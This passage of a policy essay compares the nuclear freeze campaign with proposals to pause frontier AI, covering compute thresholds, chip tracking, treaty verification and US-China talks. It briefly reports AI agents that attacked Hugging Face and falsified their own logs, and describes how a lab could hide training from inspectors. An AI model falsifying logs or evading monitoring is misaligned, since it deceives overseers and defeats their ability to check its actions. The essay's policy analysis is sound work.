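The demand also spared Forsberg from choosing a number. Diplomats had spent years haggling over how many missiles each side could keep, but a freeze took the arsenals as they stood. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) sums it up as "We stop where we are -- together." Dorothy Eldridge, who led the New Jersey branch of SANE, said in 1982 that the freeze gave ordinary people "a common-sense handle on a complex, deeply threatening problem". She thought the debate over the SALT II treaty had been so technical that most people left it to the experts.

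Forsberg's longer explanations included details that did not appear on placards. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, she would have let both sides repair old missiles or replace them with identical ones. They could also replace old submarines one for one, if the new submarines carried only existing missiles. Some reactors might have to keep running, because warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half every 12 years and has to be replaced. Many fighter aircraft could carry either ordinary or nuclear bombs, and Forsberg offered several ways of dealing with them without settling on one.

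### The freeze at the ballot box and in Congress

The demand for a freeze was very popular. In November 1980 it won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it, and in March 1982 it won in 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, and the campaign delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. Wittner estimates that about a third of the US electorate could vote on it, which made it the largest single-issue referendum in the country's history.

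These votes were not binding. Californians, for instance, instructed their governor to write to the president. The Heritage Foundation argued that a yes-or-no question could not capture what people thought about nuclear policy, and that many voters had used it to express a general hope for fewer weapons. This is a fair point about the referendums, although support was similar in five polls in 1983, which averaged 72% in favour and 20% against.

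Congress was harder to win over. On 5 August 1982 the House rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202 and chose a rival resolution that put reductions first. After Democrats gained seats that November, the House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a similar measure.

### What the critics said

The Reagan administration argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead. Richard Burt of the State Department said that the Soviet Union had 600 intermediate-range missiles with 1,200 warheads that could hit Western Europe, and that the United States had nothing equivalent. Edwin Meese, a White House adviser, compared the Soviet proposal for a freeze in Europe to stopping a football game when one team was ahead 50 to 0. Hatfield replied that the United States had over 9,000 warheads in total and the Soviet Union 7,000. Each side used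 the comparison that favored it, and because the two arsenals contained different kinds of weapons, no single count could show who was ahead.

Some critics accepted that the two sides were roughly equal but still opposed a freeze. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, thought the type of weapon mattered more than the number. A freeze could leave both countries with missiles that were easy to destroy on the ground and forbid them to build safer replacements. Having such vulnerable missiles might tempt a leader to fire first.

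Critics also doubted that anyone could verify the whole freeze. The Texas Observer (1982) reported that experts disagreed on several points, including whether a halt to warhead production could be checked. Supporters reasonably replied that missile production would be easier to check under a total halt, because any new missile leaving a factory would be a violation. Under a partial limit, inspectors would have to work out whether a particular missile was allowed.

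Opponents in the House did the most to complicate the demand for a freeze. They could not defeat the 1983 resolution, so they added amendments until it contradicted itself in places. One amendment protected American weapons research, and another would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Both sides claimed victory when the resolution passed, and the National Academies note that the House never passed the original text.

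The campaign responded with a more precise demand. In December 1983 it decided to press Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. This version would have been legally binding, and the campaign lost support in Congress because of it. Some members had voted for both the freeze and the MX missile, and they could not vote for the new version without giving up the MX.

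### What an AI campaign would halt

Supporters of the nuclear freeze could point to the missile or the test explosion they wanted to stop. People who want to halt frontier AI have to choose which of several things to stop, and each choice misses part of what they want to halt.

- *Training.* A ban on training any new AI model would be clear, but it would also stop small models that detect bank fraud or forecast the weather. Exempting them requires a line between small and large, or safe and dangerous.
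- *Size.* Governments can set a limit on training compute. A number is easy to write into law, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.
- *Capability.* A rule could forbid models that can, say, break into well-defended computer systems. This is closest to what people fear, but a developer may only learn what a model can do after training it, and a test can miss an ability.
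- *Autonomy.* A rule could forbid AI agents to act without a person's approval. But the same model can answer questions or work as an agent, depending on the software that a customer connects to it.
- *Release.* Governments could stop companies from selling new models, but a model can do harm before its release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

A campaign could try to avoid the choice by asking developers to stop where they are, as the freeze did. But outsiders do not know exactly how far AI companies have got, because the most capable models may be unreleased and companies often keep the size of their training runs secret. Developers can also make an existing model more capable after its main training, by training it further on particular tasks or giving it better tools. The American and Soviet governments could modernise old weapons too, which is why Forsberg's version allowed repairs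 but not improvements. Repairs and improvements are much harder to tell apart in software, since a company may fix a fault and add an ability in the same update.

### Why it matters that AI improves by degrees

AI Frontiers notes that a country either has the bomb or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually. A device with too little plutonium does not explode at all, but a model trained with 10% less computing power than the law allows is nearly as useful as one trained at the limit. Any limit on AI that a campaign demands will therefore look somewhat arbitrary, and companies will ask why a model just below it is safe when one just above it is not.

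The contrast is weaker for the freeze than for the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. By 1980 both superpowers had possessed the bomb for decades, and the freeze would have stopped them from adding warheads to arsenals that were already enormous. Each new missile changed the balance only slightly, but campaigners could still ask for a halt because missiles came in whole units.

An agreement may even survive more easily if small violations bring only small gains. Supporters of the freeze argued that with 20,000 to 30,000 warheads on each side, a few secret ones would make no military difference. If AI improves smoothly, a developer who goes slightly over a limit also gains only a little, and the other parties may not need to abandon the agreement. This argument fails if AI systems at some point start to improve themselves quickly, since a small lead could then become a very large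 one. Many people who want a halt expect something like this.

### What AI campaigns have asked for

The best-known early demand came in a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but it did not explain how to measure power. The following month, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was still building on GPT-4 in ways that raised safety issues. Without changing anything, OpenAI could therefore say it was not doing what the letter opposed.

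In 2025 campaigners tried other approaches. The "Global Call for AI Red Lines", launched at the United Nations in September, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. In October the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement has more than 136,000 signatures, according to a campaign leaflet, *AI Safety Briefing*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a much more detailed agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China.

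Two more demands came in 2026. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. In September, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, called for a treaty with China to ban recursive self-improvement, which he described on NBC as "AI that can train itself", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

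| Demand | Who must act | What it would limit | What triggers the limit | When it ends | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, 1980 | The US and Soviet governments | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons | Any new test, warhead or missile | It leads on to negotiated reductions | Aircraft that can carry both nuclear and ordinary bombs |
| Pause letter, 2023 | AI labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Training | A system "more powerful than GPT-4" | After at least six months | How to measure power |
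| Red-lines call, 2025 | Governments | Dangerous uses and behaviour | Crossing an agreed line | No end given | Where the lines are |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | It names nobody | Development of superintelligence | Work on AI that outperforms people at nearly everything | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | How to tell that a system is about to qualify |
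| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | The US, China and other governments | Large training runs and some research | 10²⁴ FLOP, or research towards superintelligence | When development can go ahead safely | Which research counts |
| Pacing letter, 2026 | The US government | Nothing yet, since it asks for tools | None | None | How fast is too fast |
| Khanna's treaty, 2026 | The US and Chinese governments | Recursive self-improvement | AI that trains itself without people | No end given | How much human involvement is enough |

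MIRI's draft is the most precise AI demand here, and the hardest to fit on a placard. The superintelligence statement is simple enough to fit on one, but supporters of a ban don't all define superintelligence the same way. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban, describes it as a mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI*. His partner in the House, Greg Casar, defines it in a Grabien transcript, *Dem Rep. Casar*, as AI so powerful that people cannot control it or turn it off. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds that it could overpower a country's national security institutions.

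These differences would matter in court. Under Casar's definition, a company could argue that its new system is legal because it has an off switch. A regulator might not be able to prove otherwise until someone tried the switch and it failed. A definition based only on ability, like the one in the superintelligence statement, avoids that problem. But a ban using it would also cover a very capable system that people could control, which some supporters might want to keep.

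Sanders and Casar have at least turned their demand into a bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that it would also pause advanced AI development. The department could write the detailed definitions that the slogan leaves out and revise them as the technology changes.

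Sanders (2026) has also asked Trump to make a deal with China's president, Xi Jinping, as Reagan did with Gorbachev. But the treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 named particular types of missile, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so negotiators would have nothing to list. However, neither country would have to give up anything it already owns, which is an advantage over the nuclear case.

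Whether Khanna's demand applies depends on how much of the work people still do. He told NBC that no system can yet train itself, and his description suggests that a system would count as doing so only if people dropped out of the process entirely. But AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic. A company could let them do nearly all the research on the next model, keep one engineer to approve each step, and say that a human was still in charge. A treaty would have to specify which decisions people must make themselves and how much time they must have to make them.

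Khanna seems to know that this work still has to be done. He wants American and Chinese experts to draw up safety recommendations and ways to check compliance, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*. He has also written to ask three Chinese AI companies whether they would accept outside inspections. He admits that a treaty is unlikely soon.

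### How a compute threshold decays

A compute threshold looks like the closest thing in AI to a limit on missiles, because it is a number. But the same threshold allows more capable models over time, because developers keep getting more ability from a fixed amount of training compute, whereas a missile that counted towards a limit in 1983 was still one missile in 1986.

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that California and New York use to identify frontier developers. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of *r* every year, then after *t* years a developer would need only 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP to match a model that needs 10²⁶ today.

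| Years from now | FLOP needed if efficiency improves threefold a year | FLOP needed if it improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After three years at the slower rate, a developer could build the same model with less than 4% of the permitted compute. Using the full allowance would produce a model as good as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, which is 27 times the limit. At the faster rate, the model would be as good as one that takes 216 times the limit today. The same law would therefore allow far more capable models.

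A lower limit would only delay the problem. A model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained under the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft after about four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster one.

Nobody knows the real rate precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is close to a threefold improvement each year. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months is equivalent to an improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold. A sixfold rate is higher than either estimate, but it could become realistic if AI systems speed up AI research.

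The decay may be slower for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods that help most at very large scale. If that pattern continues, a low threshold would last longer than the table suggests. These studies mostly measured how well models predict text, so they do not show how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous skill, such as hacking, is falling.

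Governments can lower a threshold as methods improve. California's law requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. But the recommendations take effect only if lawmakers adopt them, and each reduction brings more developers under the rule, including some who are doing nothing dangerous.

The other remedy is to slow the research that makes training more efficient, as MIRI's draft would. Forsberg's proposed ban on testing was similar, because it would have kept both sides from improving their weapons even if they built no more of them. A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce, because seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of miles away, while a researcher can often try out a better training method on a few computers. Many people would also see it as a restriction on science and free speech.

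### Whether a vague demand is good enough

Defenders of simple demands can reply that the freeze was vague too. The National Academies point out that it never had an authoritative detailed text. Senator Alan Cranston, who supported arms talks, said in 1982 that "we cannot let infinite detail get in the way". The physicist Marvin Goldberger saw plenty to dispute in the various freeze proposals but thought their real purpose was to get leaders' attention.

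Experts did start to supply these details. In 1982 the Federation of American Scientists (1982) held hearings on what the two countries could realistically freeze, when each part should take effect and how to negotiate it. Later hearings dealt separately with the ban on making fissile material, the test ban and the limits on testing other weapons. By then the slogan had already helped opponents of the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the movement with prompting the December 1982 votes that held up money for the MX, and says no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons programme.

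The two governments never signed a freeze, but by Wittner's account they had stopped testing, developing and deploying new nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator, broadly accepted Wittner's view that protest had changed Reagan's policy but disagreed with him on some important points, according to the Wilson Center. The end of the Cold War was also a major reason for the halt. Even so, the case shows that a campaign can influence policy without a treaty ready to sign.

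But vagueness also let politicians claim to agree. In April 1982 Reagan told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you", but kept opposing the freeze. According to a Foreign Policy Association summary, he weakened the movement when he later embraced disarmament, and people lost sight of the narrower goal of stopping production. Some members of Congress similarly voted for both the freeze and the MX missile.

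AI companies have even more room to do this. A company can delay one model, announce that it is pacing itself and carry on with the rest of its plans. If it releases a model after twelve months instead of the ten it had planned, it has slowed down, but outsiders cannot check because only the company knows its original plan. Amodei says in his own proposal to slow the industry that "progress will still seem fast", so the public might notice no difference even if every company kept its word. After Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, Sanders objected that a driver heading for a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. The companies could agree to a slower pace much more easily than to a pause.

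A vague demand is less risky when someone with opposing interests has to agree to the details. If Washington and Moscow had negotiated a freeze, each would have searched the other's draft for loopholes. An AI company that promises to slow down writes its own terms, so Khanna's treaty is a better starting point than a general request for companies to slow down, even though his definition of self-improvement needs work. American and Chinese negotiators would each have a reason to object to a definition that let the other country's companies carry on as before.

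AI advocates who keep a simple slogan can still ask politicians to vote on something specific. When the freeze campaign did this in 1984, it lost some of its supporters in Congress but learned which of them would give up a missile. A bill that let federal officials stop a training run would similarly test politicians who say AI should slow down.

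## Counting warheads and checking AI development

Opponents of halting AI training in the United States usually ask how anyone would know that China had stopped too. Campaigners for the nuclear freeze heard the same question about the Soviet Union. They could reply that missiles are large, missile bases are hard to hide, and each government was already watching the other's.

Counting also gave the public a number to follow. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, a decline people can understand without knowing anything about missile design. One chart circulated during the freeze campaign showed all the explosives of the Second World War as a single dot, surrounded by about 6,000 dots for the nuclear arsenals of the early 1980s.

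For most of the Cold War, neither superpower could count the other's warheads, and neither let the other's inspectors in.

### Counting from space

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. The agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers, meaning the underground silos and submarine tubes that hold the missiles. The United States kept 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Satellites could photograph a silo while crews were still digging it, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

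But a satellite cannot see how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone. In 1970 the United States began deploying a missile with three warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Soviet Union soon deployed similar missiles. The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, while the number of launchers hardly changed. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. Every missile of a given type counted as carrying the most warheads its owner had ever tested on that type, even if it actually carried fewer.

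Inspectors came much later because Soviet leaders had long regarded them as spies. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. The two countries settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which each side could check from outside the other's territory. American inspectors first entered Soviet missile bases in July 1988, almost 43 years after Hiroshima, under the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed the year before.

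### How inspectors checked New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows how counting worked at its best. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use.

The United States and Russia first told each other what weapons they had. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), they kept a large database of the locations, numbers and technical features of the weapons the treaty limited, and notified each other of changes. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* counted more than 2,300 notifications in less than two years.

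Inspectors then checked samples of these declarations. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with weapons in storage or awaiting destruction. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the hosts could cover the warheads to keep their design secret, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

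Inspecting just ten missiles a year can be enough to deter cheating. If a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and could not predict which ones inspectors would choose, ten random checks would have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of finding none of the extra warheads. The inspectors would therefore have about a 65% chance of catching the country within a year and an 88% chance within two.

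New START was less thorough in some ways than the treaty it replaced. American inspectors had once monitored the missile factory at Votkinsk continuously, but under New START Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The new treaty also allowed fewer inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which defended the treaty, calculated that its 18 inspections were equivalent to 28 under the old rules, because one visit could now check what had previously taken two. Inspectors also had only 35 sites to cover, all in Russia, down from 70 in four countries under the earlier treaty.

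Even this treaty left most warheads uncounted. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, and it did not count warheads in storage. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the United States and Russia each hold more than 5,000 warheads, so the limit of 1,550 covered less than a third of either arsenal.

### The end of New START

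Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Putin demanded that Washington end its support for Ukraine and bring French and British weapons into the talks, but he said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits. American officials then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether it did. One critic quoted by RFE/RL argued that the United States should never have observed the limits without demanding that inspections resume.

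New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's limits informally, and the United States had not replied, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Trump later rejected the offer. He wants a new agreement that includes China, which has just over 600 warheads and says the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first.

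On 19 November the three presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. In December there were still no negotiations on limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The paper recommends that all three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they talk. Forsberg's Call also asked for a freeze, 46 years earlier.

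AI advocates who cite nuclear inspections between Washington and Moscow as a model should say that these inspections have ended. They worked for about three decades, including years when relations were very bad, and stopped when one government no longer let inspectors in. Satellite monitoring continued because it didn't require the other government's permission.

### What resists counting in AI

The model itself is the hardest thing to count. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A fast office connection, at ten gigabits a second, could send a copy abroad in under half an hour. Inspectors who watched a crew destroy a missile knew there was one fewer, but a company that deletes a model in front of an inspector may have another copy elsewhere.

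A model's capabilities are also invisible from outside the data centre. A photograph shows cooling equipment and power lines, which look much the same whether the computers are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The same chips can do either job, and an operator can switch them from one to the other within hours.

Nuclear inspectors also deal with equipment that has permitted uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, so IAEA inspectors visit such plants to check that this isn't happening. But they can weigh and sample the uranium, and the closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the chip.

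### How many chips a training run needs

An inspector can estimate the number of chips from the size of the training run. If a run needs *C* operations, each chip can do *p* operations a second, the developer keeps the chips busy for a share *u* of that capacity, and the run lasts *t* seconds, then

number of chips = *C* ÷ (*p* × *u* × *t*)

A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, assuming 40% utilisation. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does about 3.5 × 10²¹. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would therefore take about 29,000 chips. The table repeats this calculation for three limits that governments or campaigners have proposed or adopted, allowing 1.4 kilowatts per chip for the servers and cooling.

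| Limit on training compute | Who uses it | Chips for a 100-day run | Chips for a one-year run | Power for the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York | 29,000 | 7,900 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | European Union | 2,900 | 790 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | 290 | 79 | 0.4 megawatts |

Forty megawatts would supply more than 30,000 American homes, so an intelligence agency could hardly miss a site using that much power, though it might not know what the site was for. The 290 chips fit into about 36 servers, which a university or a medium-sized company could keep in an ordinary machine room. The lower limit catches dangerous work earlier but is much harder to check.

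These figures depend on the chip. One five times faster would cut the 29,000 to 5,800, so a treaty would have to count total computing power, with each type of chip rated for speed. The limit would also need to fall as training methods improve.

### Which violations would show

| Violation | What might reveal it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A 10²⁶ FLOP run at a secret site | Chip sales, electricity use, satellite images | Probably |
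| The same run, split between ten secret sites | Chip sales, fast cables between the sites | Perhaps, since each needs only 4 megawatts |
| The same run at a declared data centre, disguised as customer service | Computer logs, devices that monitor the chips | Not without access |
| A 10²⁴ FLOP run at a secret site | Missing chips | Unlikely |
| More training for an existing model | Company logs, staff | Not without access |
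| A copy of a banned model | Staff, or the model's later use | Unlikely |
| Research on more efficient training | Staff, internal documents | Unlikely |

Random checks could help with missing chips, as they did with extra warheads. Suppose a country declares 5 million chips but has secretly moved 29,000 of them, or 0.58%, to a hidden site. If inspectors picked serial numbers at random and asked to see each chip, they would need about 515 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country had moved only 290 chips, they would need nearly 52,000. Both figures assume that the declared list is complete and that inspectors can recognise a fake chip.

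SALT I shows the risk of limiting only what is easy to see. The superpowers accepted a limit on launchers and then competed by putting more warheads on each one. AI developers under a limit on large training runs could similarly compete by improving their methods and training existing models further.

### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes an early and careful argument that governments could check compliance with an AI treaty. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties that limited American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear testing. The strongest verification system for each type of treaty had no known major failure and detected the few known serious violations.

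Weaker inspection systems have failed. IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on the sites that countries declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave the inspectors much stronger powers.

Baker applied these lessons to one activity, training models on large numbers of specialised chips, and to one method, checks built into the chips. Baker concluded that if governments prepared properly, the main difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owners' secrets, and a limited inspection system that they could expand when politicians wanted more. Rough calculations suggested that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less.

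The nuclear record is a little less reassuring than it seems, because it omits any violation that nobody detected, and detection did not always restore compliance. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019. Baker also conceded that governments would probably accept less trouble and expense for AI, because they considered it less urgent. That may be changing after the incidents of 2026.

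### Tracking the chips

Chip tracking has the most technology ready. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so an inventory could start with their sales records. A trusted server can check where a chip is now by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind for its customers.

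This method assumes that the chip's owner cannot fake the reply and that older chips can run the software. It also needs Chinese cooperation, but Chinese officials already distrust American chips. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold to China, and Nvidia denied there were any.

The inventory would also start with large gaps. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for nearly five of the 10²⁶ FLOP runs in the table. Nobody can verify a limit of 29,000 chips while estimates of smuggled chips vary this much.

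### Monitoring the data centres

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a facility monitored by inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small unregistered cluster would be of little use for cheating.

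There is a treaty text but no census of the world's chips. The draft assumes that the US and Chinese governments both want a halt badly enough to police their own companies and universities. Sixteen chips is only two servers, so the rule would affect many laboratories and businesses far from the frontier. This is probably the strongest objection to it.

Inspectors would still need to know what the monitored chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Baker and several colleagues, describes six largely independent kinds of check. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate devices that monitor the chips or the cables between them. The other three rely on people, such as through interviews and protected whistleblowing. A cheat would have to defeat several of these checks at once. But engineers have not yet built or tested much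 of the equipment, and a government that owns the data centre would have plenty of time to try to break it.

### Putting inspectors inside AI companies

Some researchers think governments can start without that equipment. In an essay for AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety propose "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, enter the data centres, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but they could not change anything.

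Inspectors with this much access could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by satellite. They could find the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether those jobs were improving AI or serving customers. They could limit how long AI agents work without human involvement, or measure how much a model improves with further training and block its release if it improves too much. Choussat and Khoja argue that most of the necessary records already exist, because AI companies log experiments and often record employees' screens and keystrokes.

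Their plan depends on three assumptions. Both governments must fear uncontrolled AI more than they want to win. Chip suppliers' records must be good enough to reveal any large project outside the inspected companies, though the smuggling estimates suggest that they are not yet. Finally, spies must already be able to steal a company's secrets, so that sharing them with inspectors does little further harm.

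The last assumption is the weakest. A spy may get part of a company's research after months of work, while an inspector would see nearly all of it on an ordinary day. New START let the hosts cover their warheads because inspectors could count them without seeing their design. But an inspector who reads enough of an AI company's logs to tell whether a training method is allowed has also learned the method. An American official who believes that the United States is ahead would see such inspections as giving the lead away.

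Another problem is that AI agents can falsify their own logs, as some of those that attacked Hugging Face did. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could search a company's files using its own AI agents or trusted outside ones. But like METR's investigators, the inspectors could not be sure the agents had not misled them.

Choussat and Khoja say that if one country refused inspection, the other could still slow that country's AI development with export controls, cyberattacks or sabotage of suppliers. A government that expected such coercion would have more reason to hide its projects.

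The proposal is still useful because a government can try it at home. Congress could give federal inspectors this kind of access to American companies without China's agreement, and could keep the secrets within the United States. Those inspectors would also be more independent than the auditors that companies choose under the White House accord.

### What the US–China AI dialogue has produced

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not yet about inspection. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was due in November, according to the Chinese account relayed in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

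On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him on the aim of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". After the Shenzhen summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

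This goes a little further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even that narrower principle is hard to enforce. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that governments have not agreed what human control of a nuclear launch means or how to hold anyone to it.

The incident channel can't do much yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to share and employ technical staff to handle them. California's and the EU's reporting laws could serve as models for the US requirement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results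 might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

The Shenzhen summit gave him little reason to change his mind. China said there would be more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump, in his speech there, rejected any global regulation that would control or restrain AI. By December the dialogue had produced a planned warning channel, a principle about military decisions and a promise to compare testing methods, but no limit on AI development and no right to inspect anything.

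Nuclear history suggests that such small steps can still be worthwhile. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit launchers. The hotline did not cause that agreement, but it was useful in a crisis with or without one.

### Whether to ask for research or an agreement first

Campaigners can ask governments to develop verification tools now and negotiate limits later. "Pacing the Frontier" takes roughly this approach. Such a request is easier to support than immediate limits, and it addresses the objection that a treaty would rest on trust. But a government can fund research indefinitely without stopping any AI development, and sceptics can always think of another way to cheat.

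Others ask for the agreement now. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Asking now keeps attention on the decision campaigners want, but they should be ready for a politician to ask how anyone would detect a secret run on 290 chips, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The talks of 1963 show the risk of insisting on more verification than the other side will accept. The United States had a real technical reason for wanting inspections, since instruments of the time could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. But the disagreement helped prevent a complete ban, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests. In 1972 they limited the parts of their arsenals that they could already observe, and the arms race moved to the parts that were hidden.

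A campaign could avoid both mistakes by asking for a limited agreement that existing methods can check, and for research to extend it. The agreement might at first cover only the largest training runs and rely on chip makers' sales records and declared data centres, with set dates for adding inspections and lowering the size threshold. Baker's history supports this gradual approach, because every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. For example, the superpowers accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

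Such a campaign could also publish the number of advanced chips under international inspection, just as nuclear campaigners could tell people how many warheads there were. No advanced chips were under international inspection in December 2026.

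## Fast spread of AI without an equivalent of fissile material

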